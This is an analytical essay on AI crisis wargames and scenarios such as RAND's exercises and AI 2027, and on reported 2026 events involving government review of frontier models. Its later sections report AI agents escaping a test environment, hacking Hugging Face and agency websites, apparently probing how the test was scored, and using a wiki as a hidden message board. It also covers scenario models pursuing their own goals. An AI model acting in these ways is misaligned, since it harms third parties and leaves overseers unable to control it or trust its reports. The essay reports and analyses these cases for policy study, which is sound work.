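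Despite its funding, the government also lacked reliable information. The officials had no independent way to assess how dangerous FlowGPT was, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them, which might be biased. They thought governments could use public funding and purchasing contracts to obtain better information. That is easiest before the money has been paid, because a government can make inspection a condition of its first grant instead of having to ask for it as a favour during a crisis.

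In the second turn, the players learn of a competing model that is as capable as FlowGPT but has few safeguards. It is open-weight, so anyone can download it. The officials have some influence over a developer that needs public money, but none over people who run the competing model on their own computers. Seizing FlowGPT's developer in the first turn would not have helped them in the second.

The officials also lost time because nobody had agreed beforehand when a wave of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis. According to RAND, they spent part of the session debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

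*Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation of a crisis centred on a leading AI lab, which the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran in Washington in April 2025. Players received ambiguous intelligence that the lab might have lost control of a model. Later they saw signs of foreign interference and heard that China might have discovered AGI. Players represented China and US bodies such as the Central Intelligence Agency and the State Department. The lab is not among the roles listed in the paper.

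A real official would first call the lab and ask if the model had escaped. The players had to work from intelligence reports instead. They struggled to verify what they were told, decide how strongly to respond, and determine the legal limits of national security action. The institute does not report what they decided. One participant, Peter Huang, concluded that the government had "no plan, no manual" for any of these events.

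| Exercise | Runs | What players wanted from companies | What they thought governments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Proof that the company had reached AGI; a framework for working together | A quick way to judge what AGI would change |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Help with shutting down machines and analysing the rogue agents | The means to switch off selected systems |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Possibly limits on access to models | Early warning of outbreaks |
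| RAND Europe | 3 | Honest information about the model's risks | Independent testing |
| Institute for Security and Technology | 1 | Not reported | A plan, according to one participant |

### What changes when nobody plays the lab

The lack of takeover proposals in Robot Insurgency is weak evidence that officials dislike the idea of seizing an AI company, because no company refused to help them. In a Day After AGI exercise, the president's advisers can recommend that a lab shut down its newest model that night and then move on to the next item. If someone played the lab's chief executive, she might answer that hospitals depend on the model, or that she will obey when a judge tells her to. The advisers would then have to decide how much force to use, and someone might well suggest seizing the company.

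The staff papers may have a similar effect. The president in AI 2027 gets a memo that includes full nationalisation among its options. RAND's players also start from prepared courses of action. They can suggest others, but they have only two hours for two crises. Smith and colleagues do not list the options in the Robot Insurgency staff papers, so we cannot tell whether the players decided against a takeover or were never offered one.

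Bargaining with the company is also missing. In Two Moonshots, the players discussed giving the company money, energy and data, but a real chief executive would have negotiated. Knowing how much the officials feared China, she could have asked for more or refused to let inspectors in. In Intelligence Rising's online game, the American team did have to deal with such behaviour when Alphabet's player went further than they had agreed.

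The format allows for bad information. Players in Two Moonshots could doubt the company's claim, and the European officials worried that the developer's account was biased. But the text of a written briefing is fixed, while a live executive can find out what the officials already know, admit that much and leave out the rest. Company players in Intelligence Rising often misled governments about how much safety mattered to them.

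Real AI companies are also planning for such a crisis. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives expect a large incident, most likely a cyberattack that cuts people off from their banks, the internet, or even power and water. The first turn of Robot Insurgency involves a similar incident. The executives assume that the Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would then move fast to shut down AI, but would struggle because Congress might lack the expertise, the economy now depends heavily on building AI infrastructure, and people can already download many capable models.

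In their planning, the companies focus mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives know that regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a catastrophe. So in a crisis like Robot Insurgency, officials might ask the labs for technical help while the labs were trying to prevent a shutdown. RAND's players would not notice the labs' efforts to prevent one, because neither the labs nor Congress has a part in the meeting.

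Companies have joined government exercises in person, though usually as victims or suppliers. In June 2024, federal officials and companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia held their first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). In April 2026, 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies such as Google and OpenAI came to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise meant to speed up the use of AI agents in cyberdefence, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. Companies have good reasons to help when they are under attack or when the army is a possible customer, but they would have fewer if officials were discussing how to take control of their models.

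The most suitable group so far met in May 2026 at Sunnylands, a retreat centre in California. Senior security officials from six federal agencies, congressional staff from both parties and leaders of several advanced AI labs worked through a "cyber surprise" exercise organised with RAND, which has a scenario called Cyber Surprise. They could have shown how a lab would respond to an official's demand, but Sunnylands reports only that they shared a concern about how quickly AI was advancing and whether existing systems could keep up. Participants may have been more honest because the discussions were off the record, but their answers are not public.

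Designers who cannot persuade a lab executive to play could use an AI agent instead. In a July 2026 exercise, members of two House of Representatives committees played the US government, and an AI agent played the Chinese government. The think tank CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. A similar agent could play a lab, using the company's public statements, contracts and court filings. It might not predict what a particular chief executive would do, but it could refuse a request, and the officials would then have to think of a different one.

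### What people with government experience add

Experienced officials know how little a government can do at short notice. RAND's players did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors because they had nothing better. When people who have worked in these departments doubt that the government could carry out an order, their view deserves more weight than that of a student who is confident it could.

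Players also raised problems that a story can easily leave out. In Robot Insurgency, they worried that other states would take advantage of the chaos, and asked how their own emergency measures would affect the economy. They wanted a private channel to Beijing in place before any crisis, because it would be hard to set one up within a week. One group realised that rogue agents might have compromised the telephone networks, which the government would need to coordinate the rest of its response.

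The officials in RAND's exercises probably know more about AI than a typical Cabinet does. RAND first invited people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then people from other national security agencies, and added some who had worked on AI or shown an interest in it. A real Principals Committee is made up of the president's appointees, who might take longer to understand that an AI was acting on its own, or rely more on what the leading lab told them.

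Nobody in these exercises plays the president. The group recommends a course of action, but the exercises do not show whether a president would follow it. In AI 2027, tech industry leaders help talk the president out of nationalisation, whereas RAND's players never have to compete with such people for his attention.

In both RAND's exercises and Intelligence Rising, players representing the US government often turned to partnerships with companies, even though the two groups of players had quite different backgrounds. But the rules of both exercises discouraged seizing companies. Intelligence Rising's facilitators made it harder for American teams to nationalise a company, and RAND's players never faced a company that refused their requests.

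## How much can a scenario or an exercise tell us about real governments?

The players in these exercises readily turned to partnerships. Whether we should expect the same of real officials depends on how much a game can teach us, which military wargamers have debated for decades. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), Robert Rubel, who then ran the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative". He means that a game can indicate what might happen in a situation and how one event might cause another. It can never truly predict what will happen, because real outcomes also depend on thousands of small accidents that no decision-maker controls.

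Rubel sorts problems by how much we know about them, a method he takes from John Hanley, another wargaming scholar. A navy hunting a submarine does not know where it is, but can calculate the odds that it is in each area of ocean. In other problems, everybody knows the starting position, and the outcome depends on what two opponents choose to do. War is harder still, because people often do not know which facts matter. A government facing a company that may have built a superintelligence is in much the same position. Games suit such problems because more exact methods don't work on them, but the answers are only as precise as our understanding of the problem.

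One game is enough to show that something can happen. In the online game of Intelligence Rising, the Chinese player left a line out of a treaty and the American player signed it without noticing. A diplomat who hears this story can read the next draft more carefully without knowing how often such omissions happen. Estimating how often they happen would take many games, players who decide as real officials would, and rules that make each action as hard as it is in reality.

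A game can still reveal real facts about a government. Rubel describes a homeland security game in which a state's emergency managers learned that federal help would not arrive unless they formally requested it. RAND's players similarly found that they had no list of which infrastructure to disconnect first. That gap in the government's planning exists outside the exercise's fictional robot scenario, so it is better evidence about Washington than anything the players recommended.

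How much a game can show also depends on what its designers want from it. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) summarises a scheme, associated with the RAND researcher Elizabeth Bartels, that sorts policy games by whether the designer is trying to understand a problem or solve it, and by whether research on the problem is at an early or a mature stage.

| Kind of game | Aim | Research | Closest AI exercise |
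|---|---|---|---|
| Systems exploration | Understand | Early | Intelligence Rising |
| Alternative conditions | Understand | Mature | The AI Futures Project's two runs with an unusually careful government |
| Innovation | Solve | Early | RAND's Day After AGI, when players propose new options |
| Evaluation | Solve | Mature | What RAND hopes to do after enough runs of one scenario |

Only an evaluation game could support a claim that one policy works better than another, and none of these exercises has reached that stage. It is a mistake to treat a systems exploration game as an evaluation.

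### A count that measures the rules

Suppose that in some game, an American team must roll a five or a six on one die to nationalise its leading lab, so it has a one in three chance of success. If the game is run 43 times and the team tries once in 30 of those runs, it will succeed in about ten. It would be careless to conclude that Washington nationalises the leading lab in 23% of possible futures, because that figure depends on the odds set by the game's rules and on how many teams tried.

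That 23% is the share of teams that tried, about 70%, multiplied by the one-in-three chance of success that the designers set. If a three or a four had also counted as a success, about 20 teams (47%) would have succeeded, even with the players making the same choices. If only 15 teams had tried under this easier rule, the total would again have been ten. We therefore can't tell from the total alone whether many teams tried under a strict rule or fewer tried under an easier one.

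Playing more games would only reduce the effect of luck. With 30 attempts, chance alone would usually produce between 5 and 15 successes. With 3,000 attempts, the success rate would be very close to a third, because that is the probability the designers chose. To learn about the real US government, we would need other evidence of how often a president would want to nationalise a lab, and how likely Congress, the courts and the company's staff would be to allow it.

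The same caution applies when something never happens in an exercise. No team in the 43 real games of Intelligence Rising delayed an unsafe deployment. If we treat the games as independent, we can be 95% confident that the chance of a delay was below about 7% per game. This is fairly strong evidence, but only about those players under those rules, which rewarded haste.

Facilitators, unlike dice, may not treat every team alike. The wargaming scholar Stephen Downes-Martin, cited in *Thumb on the scale* (2026), argues that the people who judge the moves are a game's dominant players rather than its impartial controllers. He also warns that an invalid game can look valid and so deceive the official who relies on it.

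Rubel uses the term "game artifact" for a defect in a game that corrupts its chain of cause and effect. For example, if an umpire looks up the outcome of a battle in the wrong table, every later decision rests on the mistake. Rubel thinks it is wrong to excuse such defects as the fog of war. In the online game, the American players could not stop Alphabet from starting work on AGI, partly because they had already used both of their actions, whereas a real president could still have made a phone call.

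League and Dawson (2026), who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that games also give players a strong bias towards action. A player who does nothing wastes a turn, but a real government can ignore a problem for years. Exercises therefore probably exaggerate how much governments would do about a leading lab. Governments did almost nothing in some runs of the AI Futures Project's exercise, which is more significant given this bias.

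### When the same people write, design and play

The scenarios and games mostly agree that China would steal from the leading lab, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their makers had reached the idea independently. Gruetzemacher and colleagues refer readers to a 2024 RAND report on securing model weights when they discuss such thefts, and AI 2027 rates OpenBrain's security on that report's scale. Eli Lifland, one of AI 2027's forecasters, was ranked first in RAND's forecasting initiative when the scenario came out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's scenario and exercise also influenced each other.

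Agreement among studies is stronger evidence when they reach their conclusions independently. Suppose a claim about governments seems as likely to be true as false, and a good study of it reaches the right answer seven times in ten. If five independent studies all support the claim, the odds in its favour are 7/3 to the fifth power, or about 69 to one. If all five took the claim from one report, they count as a single study, and the odds are only seven to three. The AI scenarios and games fall somewhere in between, because their makers read the same reports but also think for themselves.

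Biodefence exercises have had the same problem. In June 2001, former officials played Dark Winter, an exercise about a smallpox attack, with the former senator Sam Nunn as president. Its designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others, which made the outbreak almost impossible to stop. Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, consider this figure much too high. Nunn nevertheless told Congress that the game had shown him the country was unprepared. The designers of other exercises later applied some of Dark Winter's assumptions to other diseases, so the exercises agreed with one another.

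People with similar backgrounds also tend to leave out the same things. Perla and McGrady use the term "sanitary fantasy" for a game in which nothing goes embarrassingly wrong and nobody misbehaves. They doubt that the designer of a game about the Iraq war would have thought to include the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, although that abuse changed how the Arab world saw the United States. Officials who play officials in an AI exercise may also be slow to suggest that a colleague hopes for a job at the leading lab.

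The designers can reply that few people know much about both advanced AI and government, so every serious project has to draw on the same small group. Many also deny that they are trying to measure anything. A defence of wargames in the magazine War on the Rocks compares the demand for more data to criticising a historian for not using statistics. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that scenarios help people plan for futures that are plausible but not necessarily likely, and conclude that decision-makers need policies that would work in many different futures.

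The AI Futures Project makes a bolder defence of scenarios in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which is that they can be tested against events. The forecasters write down a detailed course of events, later compare it with what happened, and then speed up or slow down their forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo had done something similar in a 2021 essay about the years up to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten calls a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of that period. This method addresses the problem of shared sources well because the forecasters do not control what happens, though it works only for claims specific enough to be proved wrong.

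### When the real crisis came

A few exercises have had such a test. Perla and McGrady credit the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s with helping to train the commanders who won the war in the Pacific. Those players later did the job they had practised. Few players of AI games will ever advise a president, though some of RAND's might.

In July 2004 the Federal Emergency Management Agency ran an exercise in which a fictional hurricane flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, and Perla and McGrady see little sign that the exercise helped the agency respond. In 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that began with travellers bringing a new influenza virus home from China. The department's draft report that October described agencies unsure who was in charge and a supply chain that could not provide enough medical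 equipment. Both problems recurred when Covid arrived within months.

The Crimson Contagion exercise correctly identified weaknesses, but the government did not fix them in time. An exercise lasts days or months, while building stockpiles and new supply chains takes years and requires money from Congress. If AI exercises follow this pattern, the most reliable findings will be the players' complaints that they had no plan and no independent way to test a model, and governments may still lack both when a crisis comes.

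These few cases are not a fair sample, because people remember the exercises that resembled a later disaster and forget those about disasters that never happened. Nobody seems to keep a full record. The advocacy group ARI complains that the Pentagon does not systematically study what its wargames achieve, which leaves players at risk of "negative learning", or learning false lessons from a bad exercise.

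An untested story can also influence a government. President Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a novel by Richard Preston about biological terrorism, and was so alarmed that he asked intelligence experts how credible it was. The White House ran a wargame on the subject in March 1998, and Clinton called a special cabinet meeting in April. He then asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. According to an account that Perla and McGrady quote, the novel affected him more than anything he had learned from official sources. If an AI scenario has a similar effect, it may change the behaviour it was meant to forecast, which would make its forecasts harder to grade.

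### How AI 2027's forecasts have done

The AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's forecasts for 2025 and found that numerical measures of AI progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the forecasts without numbers were on schedule. Very few of the 2025 forecasts concerned governments, because officials hardly appear in the story before 2026.

The US government has signed defence contracts with AI labs sooner than AI 2027's forecasters expected. In the scenario, the Pentagon signs its first contract with the leading lab in late 2026. The real Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, two months after the scenario came out. It was an "other transaction" agreement, the legal form that the forecasters had picked without much confidence. In July the Pentagon awarded similar contracts to Anthropic, Google and xAI. It therefore has several suppliers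 that it can make compete with one another, rather than the single favoured supplier in the scenario.

AI 2027's forecast about **lab security** looks about right. In the scenario, the leading lab can keep out ordinary criminals in 2026 but not a determined foreign state. Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, but its policy did not require them to stop state programmes that specifically target the company. However, outsiders can see little of any lab's defences, and the theft in the scenario does not happen until 2027.

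The forecast of **China's centralisation** of AI research is the clearest miss. In the story, Beijing effectively nationalises AI research in mid-2026. The leading companies share their work in a collective led by DeepCent, and new chips go to a guarded zone beside a nuclear power station. No such merger has become public. China's leading labs still compete, and two of them, Zhipu and MiniMax, sold shares to investors in Hong Kong in January 2026. The government puts pressure on these companies, for instance over which chips they buy, but that falls well short of nationalisation. The forecast could still prove right if the plan is secret, though a plan involving most of the country's AI researchers would be hard to hide.

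AI 2027 predicted that 10,000 people would protest against AI in Washington in late 2026. The size of one march is a poor measure of public opinion. The scenario was right about public opposition to AI and may have understated it, since most American adults in the *Wall Street Journal*'s September poll wanted an immediate pause.

The forecasters' most politically important error may be the size of the lead. In AI 2027, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. By February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the real gap between the top American companies at two months or less. One reader replied that nobody was in the lead any more, because different companies were ahead in different areas. With companies that close, a president could take over one and still face another that was just as capable.

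The same reader thought that companies were releasing their best models only about a month after building them, whereas OpenBrain withholds its best models for much longer. But by November 2026, Axios had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, which is closer to the scenario.

In AI 2027, the government creates the Oversight Committee in October 2027, 30 months after the scenario came out. If events moved at 65% of the predicted pace, a year of the story would take about 18 months, and the government would create the committee around February 2029, just after the next presidential inauguration. A different president might then be in office, with different advisers and different friends in the industry.

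The AI Futures Project made a similar calculation for the year in which AIs go from automating all coding to superintelligence. At the slower pace, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland expected automated coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence about two years after that.

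AI may have advanced faster since then. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would have annualised revenue of $55 billion in 2026, and the *Wall Street Journal* put OpenAI's at about $50 billion at the end of November. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and concluded that most forecasters had expected too little progress.

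*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, graded eight of Aschenbrenner's main predictions and found three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that models anyone can download would fall far behind. Because they haven't, a government that seized or guarded a lab might still face a freely available rival, as officials did in RAND Europe's exercise. The post also states in advance what evidence would change each grade, which makes it harder to adjust the scoring later.

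### When language models play every part

Since games with people are slow and expensive, researchers have started using language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as players. Hogan and Brennen built a system called Snow Globe in which language models play all the roles, including the facilitator. The models finished a tabletop exercise about an AI incident in under a minute, while a small group of people may need 20 minutes or more.

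Hogan and Brennen also had models play the leaders of two invented countries that claimed the same province. They ran each version 20 times. When both leaders were doves, instructed to avoid war at all costs, war broke out once. With one dove and one hawk it broke out four times, and with two hawks 14 times. Hogan and Brennen warn against taking these raw probabilities too seriously. They had written the hawks' instructions and told the facilitator to "include unexpected consequences". The comparison between versions is more useful, because only the leaders' instructions changed.

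Other researchers have found that language models readily escalate conflicts. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported in 2024 that all five models in one study escalated crises in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes to the point of using nuclear weapons. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared language models with teams of national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, describes how more recent models handled simulated nuclear crises and calls the results "sobering". League and Dawson report that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of Payne's simulations.

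League and Dawson got a different result when they set up a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The models found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear only when League and Dawson ordered that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. However, they ran each version only a few times, and their game let models write their own moves, while Payne's made them choose from a menu. They therefore cannot say whether the violence in the earlier studies came from the models or from the rules. The same doubt applies to nationalisation in the games with people.

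CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* expresses the hope that cheap AI tools will let many more people run such games and bring in a wider range of ideas. Having new people write the scenarios might well reduce the problem of shared sources. But if they all use the same model to play the president, the problem will get worse, because every copy of a model has the same biases. League and Dawson compare running one model a thousand times to repeatedly weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

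Language models may also be too rational to stand in for politicians. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic wargame in which an AI represented Russia. Even with instructions about Russian priorities and institutions, current models tended to make the state behave too rationally, and could underplay its leaders' psychology and political volatility. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models are rapidly approaching expert skill at strategic planning. Better planning would not make them more realistic stand-ins, and might make them less so, since a real president in a crisis over a leading lab could be frightened, vain or badly advised. One compromise is to have people play some of the roles. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes games at the CIA in which people play alongside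 or against simulated characters.

League and Dawson want researchers to check models' play against evidence from outside the game, such as historical cases. But in their games about the Napoleonic wars, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. No government has yet seized a leading AI lab, so the closest cases are old ones, such as President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952. The training data of a model playing Truman probably covers the Supreme Court ruling that made him return the mills, so the model could reproduce what happened without being able to predict how a government would act in a new case.

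## Would a government know what the leading lab had, and act in time?

Most of the scenarios assume that American officials learn what the leading lab's unreleased models can do, and that a scare moves the government to take control. AI 2027 depicts both. OpenBrain's leaders brief the National Security Council on Agent-2 while the model is still secret, and a leaked memo about Agent-4 leads within weeks to the Oversight Committee. Events in 2026 tested both assumptions to some extent. The White House set up a review of new models before their release, and AI agents built by American labs broke into computers belonging to other companies and to governments.

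### What a lab has to tell Washington

The law requires labs to tell the federal government very little. The main arrangement is voluntary and comes from Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. A company may ask officials whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. Those partners get the model before the public does so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

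The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of how well a model can hack. The officials in AI 2027 would have learned a good deal from such tests about Agent-2, whose hacking worried them most. But the tests would not have shown that Agent-4 was pursuing its own goals, because they don't measure obedience.

The White House had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive. The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

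Officials finished the detailed rules at the start of August and presented them to selected companies on 4 August. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the rules apply only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but define neither term. Officials from several agencies share the work and encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the White House had still not published the rules by mid-October, so outsiders could not check which models they covered.

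Government testing began before the order. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to major new models before and after release. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists published evaluations of three models, all Chinese, one of which CAISI tested with Britain's AI Security Institute. The Wilson Center found no public record of how other agencies use the results.

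In December 2025 Congress used the annual defence bill to create a Pentagon body whose name recalls AI 2027, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) lists its tasks as forecasting AI development, assessing adversaries' progress, developing policies to reduce risks, and planning for AGI. Its members are senior defence officials, with no seats for company leaders, so it is closer to a planning staff than to AI 2027's Oversight Committee. Its forecasts will depend heavily on what the labs choose to tell the Pentagon. It is also part of a department that holds, in its AI strategy, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

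### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

In practice, the White House has learned more than these rules require. In March 2026, Anthropic's leaders told it that their new system, Mythos, was an "unstoppable weapon", according to people the Wilson Center cites. The company announced Mythos publicly in April. The March briefing closely resembles OpenBrain's briefing on Agent-2, which takes place 11 months later in the story.

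Later events were less like the story. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for all its customers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Officials worried that there might be a way round the safeguards that limited Fable's use for hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

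The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that a secret letter, sent without warning, in effect withdrew a technology from the whole world. The government later let Anthropic release the models to certain trusted partners. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the government had also told OpenAI to hold back more powerful models, and that by 22 July it had lifted its restrictions on both firms.

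The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. The think tank is a harsh critic of the president, but OpenAI's announcement supports its argument on this point.

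A company that has watched a competitor lose its best product overnight has a good reason to show officials its next model, but it may also have a reason to play down what that model can do. Anthropic told the White House that it had built a weapon, and three months later the government controlled the model as one. In L Rudolf L's scenario, OpenAI plays down its progress to avoid this kind of control.

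The Center for American Progress also worries that secret rules could let the president give the Republican National Committee access to the models as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats. Any member of AI 2027's Oversight Committee could expose such favouritism, but the real arrangement has no opposition members or outsiders who could do so.

### Models that stay inside the company

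The 30-day review is tied to a release, so a company that keeps a model for its own use need not submit it. Companies may consult the government about models under development, but are not required to. In AI 2027, a review of this kind would have covered Agent-3-mini, which OpenBrain sold to the public, but not Agent-2 or Agent-4, which it kept for internal use.

One reported rule requires a company to limit its own employees' access to a model and keep detailed logs while the government examines it. Fortune (2026) remarked that this would restrict a lab's internal use of its own model, which many proposed rules overlook. But the restriction applies only after a company volunteers the model, so the company has a small incentive to wait until its own researchers can spare it.

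The gap may soon matter more. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many people at both companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A company that kept its models internal out of caution would also keep them out of government review. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

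State laws go a little further. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety plans that also cover models they use internally. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. California also protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers. That could help, since a whistleblower exposes Agent-4 in AI 2027.

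European law may have the same gap. Companies must report a "serious incident", which covers deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* concludes that the attack on Hugging Face could plausibly count only as harm to property, and that the law seems to mean physical property.

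Two bills in Congress would close much of the American gap. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports on internal models that can greatly speed up AI research. That requirement would probably have covered Agent-2, which tripled the speed of OpenBrain's work. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require companies to regularly send the Commerce Department a confidential assessment of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

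IFP also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it station staff inside the labs. Those staff could notice what a company had left out of its report. In AI 2027, the government staff on OpenBrain's security team are there only to keep spies out.

### Who heard what in 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). Both found them while testing unreleased models, and told the US government first. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the weaknesses from the US government and confirmed that they were real, according to The Record's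 *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

In June an OpenAI agent breached a portal holding data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

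The difference is partly due to power. The US government can delay a lab's next product, buy its services, and protect American networks once it knows about a weakness. Australia has fewer ways to reward or punish an American company. In AI 2027, allies similarly learn about the models late and mostly from Washington.

But Washington had trouble too, so power cannot be the whole explanation. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents tampered with websites run by the Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Raw Story's *Scorn as rogue AI bots hit Trump agencies* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reported that OpenAI did not find out until much later. The Commerce Department houses CAISI, which tests AI models for the government.

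In another case, OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had spent about two months using a little-visited German programming wiki as a private message board. The company learned of this weeks before researchers exposed it in September, according to a Reuters report relayed by Common Dreams. Two Democratic members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had already written to ask whether it knew of any cases similar to the Hugging Face attack. Ryan said the company had refused to answer, Fortune (2026) reported.

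These cases suggest that a government is more likely to hear what a model can do than what it has done. A new ability makes a company look important, and telling officials about it may win their help, whereas a break-in exposes the company to lawsuits and new rules. AI 2027 seems right to show OpenBrain's leaders reporting their models' abilities more quickly than their faults.

But the story overstates how quickly a lab would notice a problem, because OpenBrain's staff notice the trouble with Agent-4 within weeks of building it. OpenAI traced the behaviour behind the July Hugging Face attack back to May (Otto, 2026, *OpenAI*). A law that makes companies report incidents cannot help with incidents they have not noticed. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI has asked for a power to investigate serious incidents as well as a duty to report them, and said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient"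 (LawAI).

Officials can also learn from a lab's employees. IFP discusses an open letter that more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed in July. The signers warned that these companies were close to fully automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling its pace. The letter gave Washington a clearer warning than most governments get in the scenarios, though a public letter could not include the confidential evidence behind the warning.

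### A warning shot in July

The attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share AI models, is the closest event so far to the warning shots in the scenarios. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped onto the internet and broke into the company's systems. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model, and carried out more than 17,600 hacking actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated in August, found that about 700 agents took part and that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

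The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Hugging Face tried to investigate with American AI models, but the models refused because of their safeguards. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise expected that defending against AI would require AI, but they did not foresee that a victim might be unable to use the best models.

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. A day earlier, it had described a separate incident in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). It later emerged that the agents had also broken into the assets of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, and outside researchers found at least a dozen other victims (Nolan, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026). Anthropic searched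 its own records and found that its models had hacked three companies. It added a fourth incident in September.

The White House reacted mildly. An official said on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, knew about the incident and was monitoring it (Rozen 2026, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). Trump said he was looking at controls on AI. On 29 September the administration announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an industry accord. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

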